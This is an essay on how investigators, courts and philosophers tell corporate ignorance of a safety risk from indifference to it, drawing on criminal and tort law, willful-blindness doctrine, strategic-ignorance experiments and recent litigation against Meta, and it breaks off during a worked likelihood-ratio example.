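# Telling ignorance from indifference in the safety failures of technology firms

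## States of mind between not foreseeing a harm and accepting it

When a company's product injures or kills people, the inquiry that follows nearly always turns to what the company knew. One explanation is ignorance, meaning that the people who decided did not foresee the harm. The other is indifference, meaning that they foresaw it and went ahead because they gave it little or no weight. Lawyers, regulators and historians have argued over the two in cases about cigarettes, cars and social media, and the same argument has begun over AI systems. It is hard to settle, partly because several states of mind lie between the two, and partly because a company that foresaw a harm and accepted it may have had decent reasons.

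In a hypothetical case, a company sells three million chargers for electric bicycles. One overheats at night and starts a fire that kills a tenant. The same facts could follow from different states of mind at the company.

Perhaps the charger's coating reacted with a new cleaning spray in a way no chemist had described, so nobody could have foreseen the fire. Perhaps old batteries caused it, and the company had tested the charger only with new ones, although a careful firm would have tested it with both. Or perhaps customers had sent back a few scorched chargers and an engineer had offered to take them apart, but a manager suspected what the engineer would find and cancelled the work.

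In the remaining versions, the managers had a test report that put the chance of a fire at one in 500,000 over a charger's life. They may have compared that figure with the figures for rival products, priced a better cut-off switch, argued for a month, added a warning and gone ahead. Or they may also have had a note from the engineers about a fix that would cost almost nothing, and left both documents unread because they were busy with a launch.

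### The ladder in criminal law

The usual terms for these states of mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states drew on when they rewrote their criminal laws. Section 2.02 defines four levels of culpability, from highest to lowest. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if he should be aware of such a risk but is not. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so everyday carelessness does not count as negligence under the Code.

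The cleaning-spray story involves none of the culpable states of mind. Skipping the test with old batteries is negligence, if the lapse was bad enough. The cancelled inspection is harder to classify, because the manager suspected a problem but had not confirmed it. Under the code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. Lawyers call deliberately avoiding confirmation willful blindness. A weaker suspicion might still amount to recklessness.

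The ladder helps less where the managers had read the report, or had it and ignored it. If both groups knew the headline figure, the code separates them, if at all, by whether the risk was "unjustifiable", which is a judgment about the risk and not about anyone's attitude. The code has no level for not caring. A callous manager who ships a product with a reasonable risk is not reckless, while a conscientious one who badly miscalculates the risk may be. The legal scholar Paul Robinson objects in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* that statutes modelled on the code define when disregarding or missing a risk deserves condemnation, but never which risks the criminal law forbids in the first place.

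Large numbers also make the category of knowledge hard to apply. If each of three million chargers has a one in 500,000 chance of catching fire, the expected number of fires is six, and if the failures are independent, the chance of no fire is about one in 400. The managers are therefore practically certain that somebody's charger will burn. Read literally, this means they knowingly cause harm, as does nearly every other mass manufacturer, but the law does not usually treat them that way. In *Against the Odds*, the philosophers Helmreich and Pritchard (2021) credit the legal scholar Kenneth Simons with showing that such companies are ethically hard to distinguish from individuals who knowingly harm particular people, even if the legal difference is defensible.

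### The same words in civil law

Civil courts, which mostly decide who must pay for an injury, use the same categories but separate them less sharply. The word "negligence" causes the most confusion. Simons's *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* distinguishes conduct negligence, the unreasonable creation of a risk, from cognitive negligence, the unreasonable failure to be aware of one. Criminal lawyers care more about the failure of awareness. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is more concerned with unreasonable conduct, whether or not the person knew of the risk. A civil jury could therefore find the charger company negligent because it never tested old batteries, or because its managers knew of the danger and weighed it badly, so the verdict alone would not show whether anyone foresaw the fire.

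The meaning of "reckless" shifts in a similar way. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that civil law generally counts a person as reckless for ignoring an unjustifiably high risk that is either known or so obvious that it should be known, whereas criminal law generally requires actual awareness. Dee Farmer, a transgender prisoner, alleged that federal officials had placed her in the general population of a penitentiary despite knowing the danger, and that another inmate had beaten and raped her there. The Court had to define "deliberate indifference" to a prisoner's safety. It placed the phrase between negligence and knowledge and chose the stricter reading, under which an official must know facts that point to a substantial risk of serious harm and must also infer that the risk exists. Product cases follow other rules, but the two-part test is still useful there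 because a company can easily hold the facts without anyone in it having inferred the risk.

### When California punishes a company

Most product lawsuits don't need to settle whether a company was indifferent, but claims for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, often do. Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Fraud is intentionally misrepresenting or concealing a material fact in order to deprive someone of rights or property or otherwise injure them. Oppression is despicable conduct that subjects someone to "cruel and unjust hardship" in knowing disregard of their rights. Malice, which matters most in safety cases, is either an intent to injure or despicable conduct with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". When the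 defendant is a corporation, the guilty state of mind must belong to an officer, director or managing agent. A junior engineer's callousness is not enough unless someone at that level authorised or ratified the conduct, or knowingly kept an unfit employee on.

This standard is harder to meet than ordinary recklessness. California's Supreme Court held in 1979 that the defendant must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and have deliberately failed to avoid them. The legislature adopted that definition in 1980, and in 1987 it added the word "despicable" and raised the burden of proof.

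A wildfire case illustrates how much the standard excludes. In September 2015 a gray pine touched a power line belonging to the utility PG&E, and the resulting Butte Fire burned more than 70,000 acres and killed two people. Contractors had removed two neighbouring trees that January, and the plaintiffs alleged that this left the pine exposed and leaning toward the line. The inspector who recommended the removal had not been trained to judge how it would affect the remaining trees. PG&E regarded wildfire as its greatest threat, and the plaintiffs argued that its safety programmes were for show.

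In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Court of Appeal threw out the claim for punitive damages under section 3294. The company spent more than $190 million a year managing vegetation, its contracts required trained staff, and nobody had told it that the tree at issue was dangerous. The court reasoned that a policy that fails to control a known risk does not by itself show a decision to ignore the risk, and that the plaintiffs had shown at most "mere carelessness or ignorance".

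The judges contrasted the fire with an earlier case about the 1978 Ford Bronco, whose roof collapsed in a rollover and killed three members of one family. In that case, the plaintiffs had evidence that Ford's decision-makers declined to test the roof's strength before production and overrode their own safety engineers, who held that unreinforced fiberglass should not be used in a passenger compartment. The jury awarded $290 million in punitive damages, which an appeal court later cut to $23.7 million.

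The California Court of Appeal also quoted a rule of evidence that deserves wider use. Evidence consistent with malice is not enough; some of it should also be inconsistent with honest mistake or negligence. PG&E's weak audits would look much the same whether its managers were confused or callous, but the decision to overrule the engineers is harder to explain as confusion.

### Accepting a risk and not caring about it

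Every product carries some foreseen risk, so foresight and a resulting injury are not enough to establish indifference. A company accepts a risk when it foresees a chance of harm and decides to proceed anyway, whether it weighed that harm fairly, poorly or hardly at all. Indifference is the narrower case in which the harm counted for little or nothing in the decision.

Tort law's standard tool for weighing a precaution against the harm it would prevent is the Hand formula, named after an American judge. A party that omits a precaution still takes due care if the burden of the precaution exceeds the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the better switch costs $5 per charger, and each charger has a one in 500,000 chance of causing a fire that does $2 million of damage on average. The expected damage is $4 per charger, so under the formula the company may leave the switch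 out.

Helmreich and Pritchard argue that this arithmetic cannot show whether a large company took care. They imagine two bus companies whose brakes fail in rare weather, with a probability low enough to satisfy the formula. One, Breakout, also owns a car service and secretly hopes for occasional bus accidents because they send passengers to its cars. The other, Flakeout, has researchers who believe they can replace the brakes with safer ones at no cost, but its board will not listen to them. Breakout intends the injuries and Flakeout is indifferent to them, yet an accident is as likely at either company as at one that tried hard to prevent it.

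A defender of the formula can answer that motives don't matter if the conduct is right, just as a dentist who enjoys causing pain may still be a good dentist. Helmreich and Pritchard reply with the example of a train conductor who correctly calculates that a ten-minute nap on an empty stretch will make him more alert and so prevent more deaths than it causes. If the train kills someone during the nap, they say, he was plainly negligent toward that person, even if the nap saves lives overall. They also cite a 1962 decision against a ship's captain who sailed on after learning that a seaman was missing. The court held that he should have turned to search even though the search would probably have failed.

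On one view, care involves trying to avoid harm. A careful agent either reasonably expects to hurt nobody or is taking steps to remove whatever makes that expectation unreasonable. This view allows exceptions, such as when a painkiller will certainly harm a few of the many people it helps. Its maker may be morally permitted to go ahead based only on the balance of harms and benefits.

The conductor example is less decisive than Flakeout suggests, since regulators approve trade-offs of that kind for whole industries. But the paper does show that an investigator can look at how a company responds when a cheap improvement turns up. A company that has accepted a risk after honestly weighing it should take the improvement, because it changes the trade-off, which an indifferent company never considered. In the charger case, the unread note about the nearly free fix is therefore much more damaging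 than the figure of one in 500,000, which both sets of managers had.

### How much of the harm they had to foresee

Whether a firm foresaw a harm depends on how specifically the harm is described. Everyone who sells batteries knows that they can burn, but no seller foresees a fire in a particular flat on a particular night. Between those extremes, the choice of description can decide a case.

*McNeal v. Whittaker, Clark & Daniels, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 2022) concerned a company that had supplied talc for Old Spice powder. Willie McNeal used the powder almost daily from 1958 to 1980 and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The supplier knew by 1971 that asbestos was a potential health hazard, and by October 1973 it had test results showing asbestos in talc. A jury found it negligent and added $3 million in punitive damages. The appeal court left the negligence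 finding in place but reversed the punitive damages. Although the supplier's executives knew that a hazardous mineral had been found in talc, the court reasoned that they did not know that *trace* amounts in talcum powder would probably make users ill. One of the first medical reports of such a link dates from 1994.

By contrast, the law firm Goldberg Segalla reports that in 2021 a federal court in California let a claim for punitive damages over asbestos in brakes proceed against Honeywell, though the case was still at an early stage. The plaintiff could not show that any senior manager had read the press articles on asbestos going back to 1948, but the court thought a jury could infer knowledge from them, and letters from an asbestos supplier also supported that inference. Honeywell's predecessor had put asbestos in its brakes on purpose, so the general hazard of asbestos was more closely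 tied to the specific hazard of the product than it was with talc.

A recent lawsuit over a death at a quarry illustrates the problem clearly. Michael Griffith, a novice at a surface mine in Garrison, Iowa, died in January 2020 after falling through a catwalk gate into a hopper of powdered lime. Someone had fastened the gate with wire instead of the proper pins. His supervisor, Travis Galloway, had inspected the newly assembled hopper that morning from his truck, by headlight, from ten to fifteen feet away. The company's safety director, John Kulper, who was off site at an office that day, agreed at trial that the inside of the hopper was "insanely" dangerous. A jury awarded $2.84 million against the two men, and the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the award in 2025, partly because of what they should have discovered.

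In February 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court reversed that result in *Griffith v. Kulper*. Iowa's workers' compensation law pays benefits regardless of fault, and in exchange it bars most lawsuits against co-workers. The exception is gross negligence, which requires knowledge of the peril, knowledge that injury is probable, and a conscious failure to avoid the peril. The justices held that the peril was the missing pins, not the hopper in general. Neither man knew the pins were missing, and a person cannot consciously fail to avoid a peril he is unaware of. Galloway's inspection might well have been negligent, but ordinary negligence does not meet the exception.

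In earlier Iowa cases decided in the workers' favour, the supervisors knew of the particular danger. In one case, they knew that a man cleaning machinery with caustic soap had a hole in his protective suit. In another, a supervisor admitted that running a lift from a pickup bed without its stabilisers was unsafe even on a calm day.

The ruling interprets one state's statute on co-workers and does not settle the liability of manufacturers. Griffith's family pointed out that harnesses, netting or a kill switch would have saved him, and nobody needed to know about the pins to see the use of a harness above a machine like that. The Iowa Supreme Court answered that the last time anyone fell in was 1996, before the company put up guardrails. That is a fair point about how probable the accident seemed, and the court's reasoning is coherent, but it gives a supervisor who stays in his truck more protection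 from liability than one who climbs up, sees the wire and does nothing. When judging a company rather than applying this statute, it is more useful to describe the harm in the least specific terms that would still have shown somebody what to fix.

### Why the diagnosis matters, and where the evidence comes from

Ignorance and indifference need different remedies. If the charger company did not know that old batteries overheat, it needs better tests and a way for a repair shop's complaint to reach someone who can stop production. Punishing it heavily for what its tests find could make matters worse by encouraging it to test less. If its managers knew and did not care, they would ignore another study. Penalties large enough to change their decisions, an outside body with power to halt sales, or different managers are more likely to work. Many companies will need some of both kinds of remedy,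 since a firm that places little value on safety will also tend to spend little on learning about it.

Outsiders can seldom tell ignorance from indifference from the product alone; they need the company's own records, which mostly come out through lawsuits and leaks. In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers can question employees under oath. Companies can generally withhold confidential advice from their lawyers, and court orders or settlements can keep the rest from the public. A leak is quicker and needs no lawsuit, but the leaker chooses the documents and nobody has to explain them under oath. Even discovery leaves questions unanswered. In a 1973 memo in the talc record before the California Court of Appeal, sales staff were told to pass questions about asbestos to three named colleagues. The plaintiff read this as concealment, but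 the judges read it as sending customers to the people who knew most. A former president of the supplier testified that it never shipped a suspect lot, but also that it had no real written policies and no documents showing that it had ever rejected one.

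## When ignorance excuses and when it was chosen

A company whose managers did not know of a danger can still deserve blame for what followed, depending on why they did not know and what they would have done if they had.

### Aristotle and the counterfactual test

Aristotle took up both points in the *Nicomachean Ethics* because he thought lawmakers needed them to assign punishments. He held that a person acts involuntarily, and so deserves pardon or even pity, when he is mistaken about the particular circumstances of his act. In his examples, a man lets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked, and another gives someone a drink to save him but kills him. Ignorance of how one ought to behave is no excuse, in his view. A manager who had no idea that a charger could overheat has the right kind of excuse, but one who knew and thought tenants' safety was none of his business does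 not.

Aristotle also distinguished acting because of ignorance from acting in ignorance. A man who is drunk or in a rage may not know what he is doing, but the drink or the rage, rather than the ignorance, explains his act. In a later book, Aristotle excuses mistakes made because of ignorance, but not some that people make in ignorance because of an emotion. The managers of the hypothetical charger company were in a similar position when they left a test report unread while preparing a launch. Their hurry was the only reason they did not know the figure for fires.

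Aristotle's last condition is regret. Someone who acts by reason of ignorance and is later pained by it has acted involuntarily. Someone who feels "not the least vexation" has not acted voluntarily either, since he did not know what he was doing, but Aristotle thought he differed enough from the first man to need a separate name, "not voluntary". The natural reading is that regret is evidence that the act went against what the person wanted all along, and that he would not have done it had he known what he was doing, since it seems odd that a later feeling could change the nature of an earlier act.

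Applied to companies, the idea gives an argument with three premises.

Premise 1: Ignorance excuses a decision only if the ignorance explains it.

Premise 2: Ignorance explains a decision only if the people who made it would have decided differently had they known.

Premise 3: What those people do when they finally learn of the harm is evidence of what they would have decided.

A company has a stronger claim to be excused for its ignorance if it changes course when it learns of a harm than if it carries on as before.

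The counterfactual test is the question in the second premise: would the firm have acted differently had it known? A firm can fail this test even though its managers really were ignorant, in which case better information would not have saved anybody. Such a firm is like Aristotle's man without regrets.

One could say that a manager who unknowingly shipped a dangerous charger, but would have shipped it even if he had known, has a bad character and a good excuse. He did not knowingly ship it, and criminal courts do not convict people of what they would have done. That may be right about blame, but an investigator who wants to know whether new tests will prevent the next fire still needs to know whether the manager would have shipped the charger anyway.

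Failing the test doesn't prove indifference, either. If the chance of a fire was tiny and the managers would have accepted it after weighing it fairly, they would have gone ahead even with full knowledge. The test must therefore count small changes as acting differently, such as adding a warning or making the nearly free fix.

### What a company does after it learns

Regret is easy to fake, since a chief executive can apologise on television whether or not anyone at the company feels sorry, and the company itself has no feelings. Conduct is harder to fake because it costs money, but a company that learns of a problem late faces different incentives from those it faced at the start.

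Suppose a safer switch would have added $5 to the cost of each of three million chargers, or $15 million in total, and recalling the chargers after sale costs $40 each, or $120 million. Managers who would gladly have paid the first sum may hesitate over the second, so their hesitation doesn't prove that they were indifferent before the sale. A recall can also be mistaken for concern, because managers who never cared about fires will order one to protect sales and limit lawsuits once newspapers have printed photographs of burnt flats.

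What a company does after discovering a fault is most revealing when those distortions are small. The best evidence is usually how it handles units it has not yet made. Fixing the next million chargers costs $5 each, just as it did for the first ones, so the company faces nearly the same decision as before, but now knows about the fault. The timing of its response is also evidence. A company that stops shipments in the week an engineer reports a fault, before any outsider has heard of it, cannot be reacting to the press, but one that waits for a regulator's letter may be.

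The dispute over deep fryers in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 U.S. Supreme Court case (full opinion on FindLaw), includes a repeat decision of this kind. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a home fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied the fryer and in August 1997 began selling its version to the American company Sunbeam. SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998, and Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the suit the next month. Pentalpha then sold the fryers to two more American retailers, so knowing about the patent in 1997 would probably not have stopped it either. This inference is uncertain, because a lawsuit is only an accusation and a lawyer had told Pentalpha in a letter that the design infringed none of the patents he had found.

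American courts exclude part of this evidence. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff may not use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a product defect, but may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The drafters feared that companies would otherwise put off repairs. Historians and regulators are not bound by this rule, and should count a prompt and expensive repair in the company's favour.

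### Blame for not knowing

The counterfactual test leaves out how the ignorance came about. A company might be horrified by the fires, recall everything and pass easily, yet have had no good reason for not testing its chargers with old batteries. Aristotle noticed this too, and later in the same book he mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. Philosophers now use the term "culpable ignorance" for ignorance that results from an earlier failure for which the person is to blame.

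Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) distinguishes the act that leaves someone ignorant from the later act done in ignorance. Her main example is a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He did not know of the danger, but he would have known if he had read a recent article in a medical journal, as he should have. Smith calls his failure to read it the "benighting act" and turning up the oxygen the unwitting act. The puzzle is whether the unwitting act adds to his guilt. Another, equally lazy doctor may have skipped the same article but never had a premature baby to treat. Only the first doctor injured a child, yet it is hard to see why that should make him more blameworthy.

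The same puzzle arises when two firms skip the test with old batteries and only one has a coating that fails. Civil courts make only that firm pay, which is reasonable if the aim is to compensate victims. But the skipped test is what matters for judging how the firms were managed, and both firms made that mistake.

Gideon Rosen took the point about earlier failures much further in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). Rosen argues that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance, and he is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier culpable failure to look, ask or think. If he didn't know he was failing then either, the blame must come from something earlier still. The regress stops only at a moment when the person knew that he was acting wrongly, all things considered, and did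 it anyway. Rosen extends this to moral ignorance, so he rejects Aristotle's view that a person who does not know how he ought to behave has no excuse. He concludes that we can hardly ever be confident that a particular person is to blame, because such knowing wrongdoing is so hard to identify from outside, but he does not claim that nobody is ever to blame.

In the charger case, an investigator following Rosen would ask why the engineers used only new batteries. Perhaps the test plan came from an older product, and the manager who approved it had not read the trade journals because he believed his staff read them, since nobody had ever told him otherwise. Nobody in this account decides to skip a check they think they ought to make. On Rosen's view there may be nobody to blame, even though it is easy to list what went wrong.

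William FitzPatrick replied in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008). His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely thinks his business practices are fair. FitzPatrick supposes that Potter never knowingly did wrong in forming or keeping his views. Potter stayed ignorant by freely indulging vices such as arrogance, laziness, dogmatism and contempt for people who disagreed with him. He had the intelligence and the opportunities to learn better, and nothing in his circumstances stopped him. FitzPatrick concludes that Potter is to blame, because one could reasonably have expected him to learn better.

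Neil Levy objected in 2009 that this expectation is unfair because Potter, given his beliefs, had no reason to reconsider them. He could have improved his views only by luck or by doing something that seemed pointless to him. Levy's objection is strong against blaming individuals, especially those raised among people who shared their errors, but weaker against blaming a company. A company can require tests for every product, even if no one in particular thinks they are necessary, rather than wait for someone to have doubts. It can also hire people whose job is to disagree. A firm with a laboratory and a safety department has the opportunities FitzPatrick requires, and usually more of them than any one banker has.

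Corporate records also make Rosen's regress shorter than it looks. Somebody usually signs a test plan, which states or implies what the company will not examine. The signer may honestly think the omissions are harmless. But if an engineer asked for one of the missing tests and the signer removed it to save a week, the investigator has found a decision to remain ignorant and can ask what the signer suspected at the time.

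### Willful blindness

If the signer suspected a great deal, he may have been willfully blind. The usual test comes from the fryer case, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Together, these conditions require more than recklessness. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk that SEB held a patent. The justices rejected that standard because it required neither a strong suspicion nor any effort to avoid knowing.

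They upheld the verdict against Pentalpha anyway. The company had researched the market and copied everything but the fryer's cosmetic features, which suggested that it considered the technology valuable. It had copied a fryer bought in Hong Kong. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many American patents and knew that goods made for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings. The most damaging evidence was that Sham hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The justices could think of no reason for this except to let him claim "plausible deniability" later. When asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham said only that patent searches are not easy.

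The second condition, which the *Model Penal Code*'s rule about high probability lacks, matters a great deal for safety. Under the fryer ruling, cancelling an engineer's inspection would probably count as a deliberate act of avoidance, but never proposing the inspection probably would not. The first condition also leaves a gap. A company's managers might think that each of ten possible hazards in a new product has a one in ten chance of being real. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one is real is about 65 per cent. The managers should expect to find something wrong, but because they don't think any particular hazard is highly probable, they are not willfully blind to any of them, though a jury could still find them reckless.

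Courts have traditionally justified the doctrine by saying that someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact is just as culpable as someone who knows it. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the one dissenter, doubted this. He wrote that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and that such a person does not know it. He thought it far from obvious that a lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly puts a lying client on the stand, and suggested that the answer may depend on a person's reasons for avoiding the truth. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary here, since a jury may treat attempts to avoid the truth as evidence that the defendant already knew it.

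In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that willful blindness is sometimes but not always as culpable as knowledge, and that the law should treat it as knowledge only when it is equally culpable. He holds that people have a duty to inform themselves before they risk harming others, and that how much blame they deserve depends on how badly they breached that duty.

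Variations on the cancelled inspection support his view. In one, the manager expects the scorched chargers to reveal a defect, intends to ship regardless, and cancels the inspection so that no report will exist when the lawsuits come. He seems no better than a manager who read the report and shipped. In another, he cancels because he can't bear to learn that he may have to call off the launch and dismiss his team, although he would do both if he saw the proof. He is weak and has behaved badly, but he is less callous than the first manager. In a third, he cancels because he needs the laboratory that week for a more urgent fault in a bicycle's brakes, so he isn't avoiding the knowledge.

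David Luban, whose *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) Kennedy cited, calls the first sort of person a fox and the second an ostrich. The counterfactual test separates them, since only the ostrich would have stopped had they known of the danger. In companies, there is also a case for treating the fox as worse than the manager who knows. A report in a file can reach a successor, a regulator or a victim's lawyer, any of whom might act on it. A fox who makes sure that no report exists keeps all of them from learning of the danger.

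### How often people choose not to know

Courts see only the few cases that reach them, so their rulings can't show how common this behaviour is. Economists have measured it in the laboratory, beginning with *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang. In their basic game, one participant chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. Fourteen of 19 people (74 per cent) chose the equal split.

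The researchers then hid the stranger's payments from another group. These participants knew that they would get $6 or $5, and that the stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make the $6 choice better for both. They could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Fourteen of the 32 participants (44 per cent) did not click. When the $6 choice did hurt the stranger, most participants now took it, compared with only about a quarter when everyone could see the payments.

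*Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of experiments with this design, found much the same across 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40 per cent of people avoided free information about how their choice would affect somebody else. Generous behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

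Those two averages allow a rough estimate of how many avoiders were ostriches. If the people who sought the information behaved as they would have if given it, then the whole drop came from those who avoided it, and about two in five avoiders (15.6 divided by 40) would have acted generously had they been told. The rest would mostly have done the same thing either way. The exact number is unreliable because it depends on that assumption and the figures come from different experiments. Still, it suggests that avoiding information is not a reliable sign of indifference, since many people behave better when they are made to see the consequences.

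In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), Zachary Grossman varied what participants had to do to stay ignorant. When they could stay ignorant by doing nothing, 45 per cent did. The figure fell to 25 per cent when they had to click to choose either option, and to 3 per cent when they had to click to avoid the information. Most people who are content not to know will not act to avoid knowing, so the Supreme Court's second condition catches the kind of avoidance people are least inclined to practise and misses ignorance that requires no action.

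A manager's decision differs from a student's choice between $5 and $6. The sums are larger, and the decision usually passes through several people, some of whom the company pays to find problems. Safety information also takes money and weeks of work to get. But no participant in these games had to worry that what they learned could be subpoenaed.

### When studies become evidence

That worry grew after two verdicts against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for endangering children. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jurors in both trials saw Meta's own research on its users.

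Days afterwards, Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, described the lesson other companies might draw. Meta had hired social scientists more than a decade earlier, partly to show that it took the effects of its products seriously. Their findings then helped persuade two juries to find against it. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the research seemed to contradict what the company said about itself in public. OpenAI and Anthropic have since hired many researchers to study how AI affects its users and to publish what they find. Vanian wrote that these companies must now consider whether to keep funding such work or suppress it.

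Eberly adds in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that AI companies already publish much less about how their products affect people, especially children, than about how the models behave. If so, fear of legal liability would reduce the research that is already scarcest. The temptation to avoid such research is much older than AI. Tobacco companies closed laboratories decades ago, and Meta stopped a study of its users for reasons still in dispute.

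However, a company has less to fear from its findings if it acts on them. Suppose a product has a one in ten chance of having a defect that will do $200 million of damage. A $1 million study would certainly find the defect, and repairing it would cost $15 million. If victims can always prove their case, a company that skips the study expects to pay $20 million in compensation, while one that does the study and makes any needed repair expects to pay $2.5 million in total. Even a company that cares only about money would then have reason to do the study.

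The bargain disappears if victims cannot prove their case without the study. Suppose only one in twenty succeeds. The company that skips the research now expects to pay $1 million and comes out ahead, while the expected damage to its customers is still $20 million. This can happen even when juries read the documents correctly. Punitive damages also favor skipping the research. In California, for example, they require the company to have been aware of the danger, so a firm that never investigated is much less likely to owe them than one that found the danger and hesitated to act.

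Testing can also create legal risk for conscientious companies. If a firm runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly safe product, each with a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent. Years later, a lawyer can read that result to a jury. Rule 407 offers little protection, because courts have generally held that it covers repairs but not the tests or investigations that led to them.

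Ignorance isn't a complete defence in American product cases. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeal court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. That rule makes it riskier for a firm not to investigate, but it helps only plaintiffs who can show that the product can cause the kind of injury they suffered, which lawyers call general causation.

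*The Knowledge Remedy* (Lahav, 2020) starts from that difficulty. The studies that establish general causation cost more than plaintiffs can afford, and defendants often have an interest in limiting them or not doing them at all. Lahav proposes that courts be able to order a defendant to pay for the missing research. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, describes this as a new kind of injunction for certain cases about toxic substances, with the research done by people independent of the company.

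*The Knowledge Remedy* uses as its model a settlement that the lawyer Robert Bilott negotiated with the chemical company DuPont, whose plant in West Virginia had released the chemical C8 into local drinking water. DuPont paid for studies of the people who had drunk the water, and a panel of three epidemiologists judged the results. Both sides had agreed beforehand that if the panel found a probable link between C8 and a disease, DuPont would not dispute general causation when residents with that disease sued, and that if it found none, the residents would give up those claims. By 2012 the panel had found probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

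The arrangement removed DuPont's reason to prefer ignorance, since DuPont would pay for the research whatever the results were. It also took about seven years. That is tolerable for a chemical, which stays the same while scientists study it, but a social network or chatbot may change several times before the first results come in.

Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, a critical account, points out that a court would order this remedy after finding misconduct by the defendant. Evidence of misconduct is most likely to be in a company's files. A company that interfered with its scientists will have left emails about it, but a company that never hired any scientists has probably left no such evidence, even though its product is the one that most needs a study.

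Wagner (2022) goes further in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*. She argues that some corporations find it cheaper to control what is known about a profitable product than to stop selling it, so liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on Lahav's remedy as one way to do this. The aim is to make the $1 million outcome in the example above unavailable. Such a rule would also change the default, as Grossman did in his experiment, so that a company would have to act to stay ignorant. It is hard to say how much investigation is enough. A duty to study every conceivable harm would be endless, and a vague duty would invite companies to commission cheap studies designed to find nothing, a practice Wagner describes in biomedical research.

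In August 2026 Meta settled claims by most American states that it had designed its apps to addict young people. Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) reported the court's approval on 26 August. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. In a statement quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the company said that the settlement would establish an independent research foundation, with which it would share data from users who consent. Those users may differ from the rest, so the foundation's researchers will have to check whether the teenagers in their data are representative.

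The settlement also provides for an independent auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal communications, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

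## How much an internal document proves

Auditors, jurors and journalists who see a company's internal documents most hope to find a memo that warned of the harm before it happened. Such a memo shows that somebody at the company foresaw the harm, but the people who made the decision may still have been ignorant of it. They may never have received the memo, or may have received it among hundreds of others and not taken it in.

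### The likelihood ratio

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under the other. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives it a simple role:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator into the hypothetical charger company starts out thinking indifference and ignorance equally probable. In the files she finds a memo that an engineer wrote a year before the fatal fire, warning that the charger might overheat with old batteries, but she finds no reply to it.

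She now needs two probabilities, both invented for this example. If the managers foresaw the fires and did not care, the chance of finding such a memo might be 90 per cent, since they probably learned of the danger from somebody who wrote it down. If they did not foresee the fires, the chance might still be 60 per cent, because the company's many engineers write about most of the things that could go wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so even odds become three to two, and the probability of indifference rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

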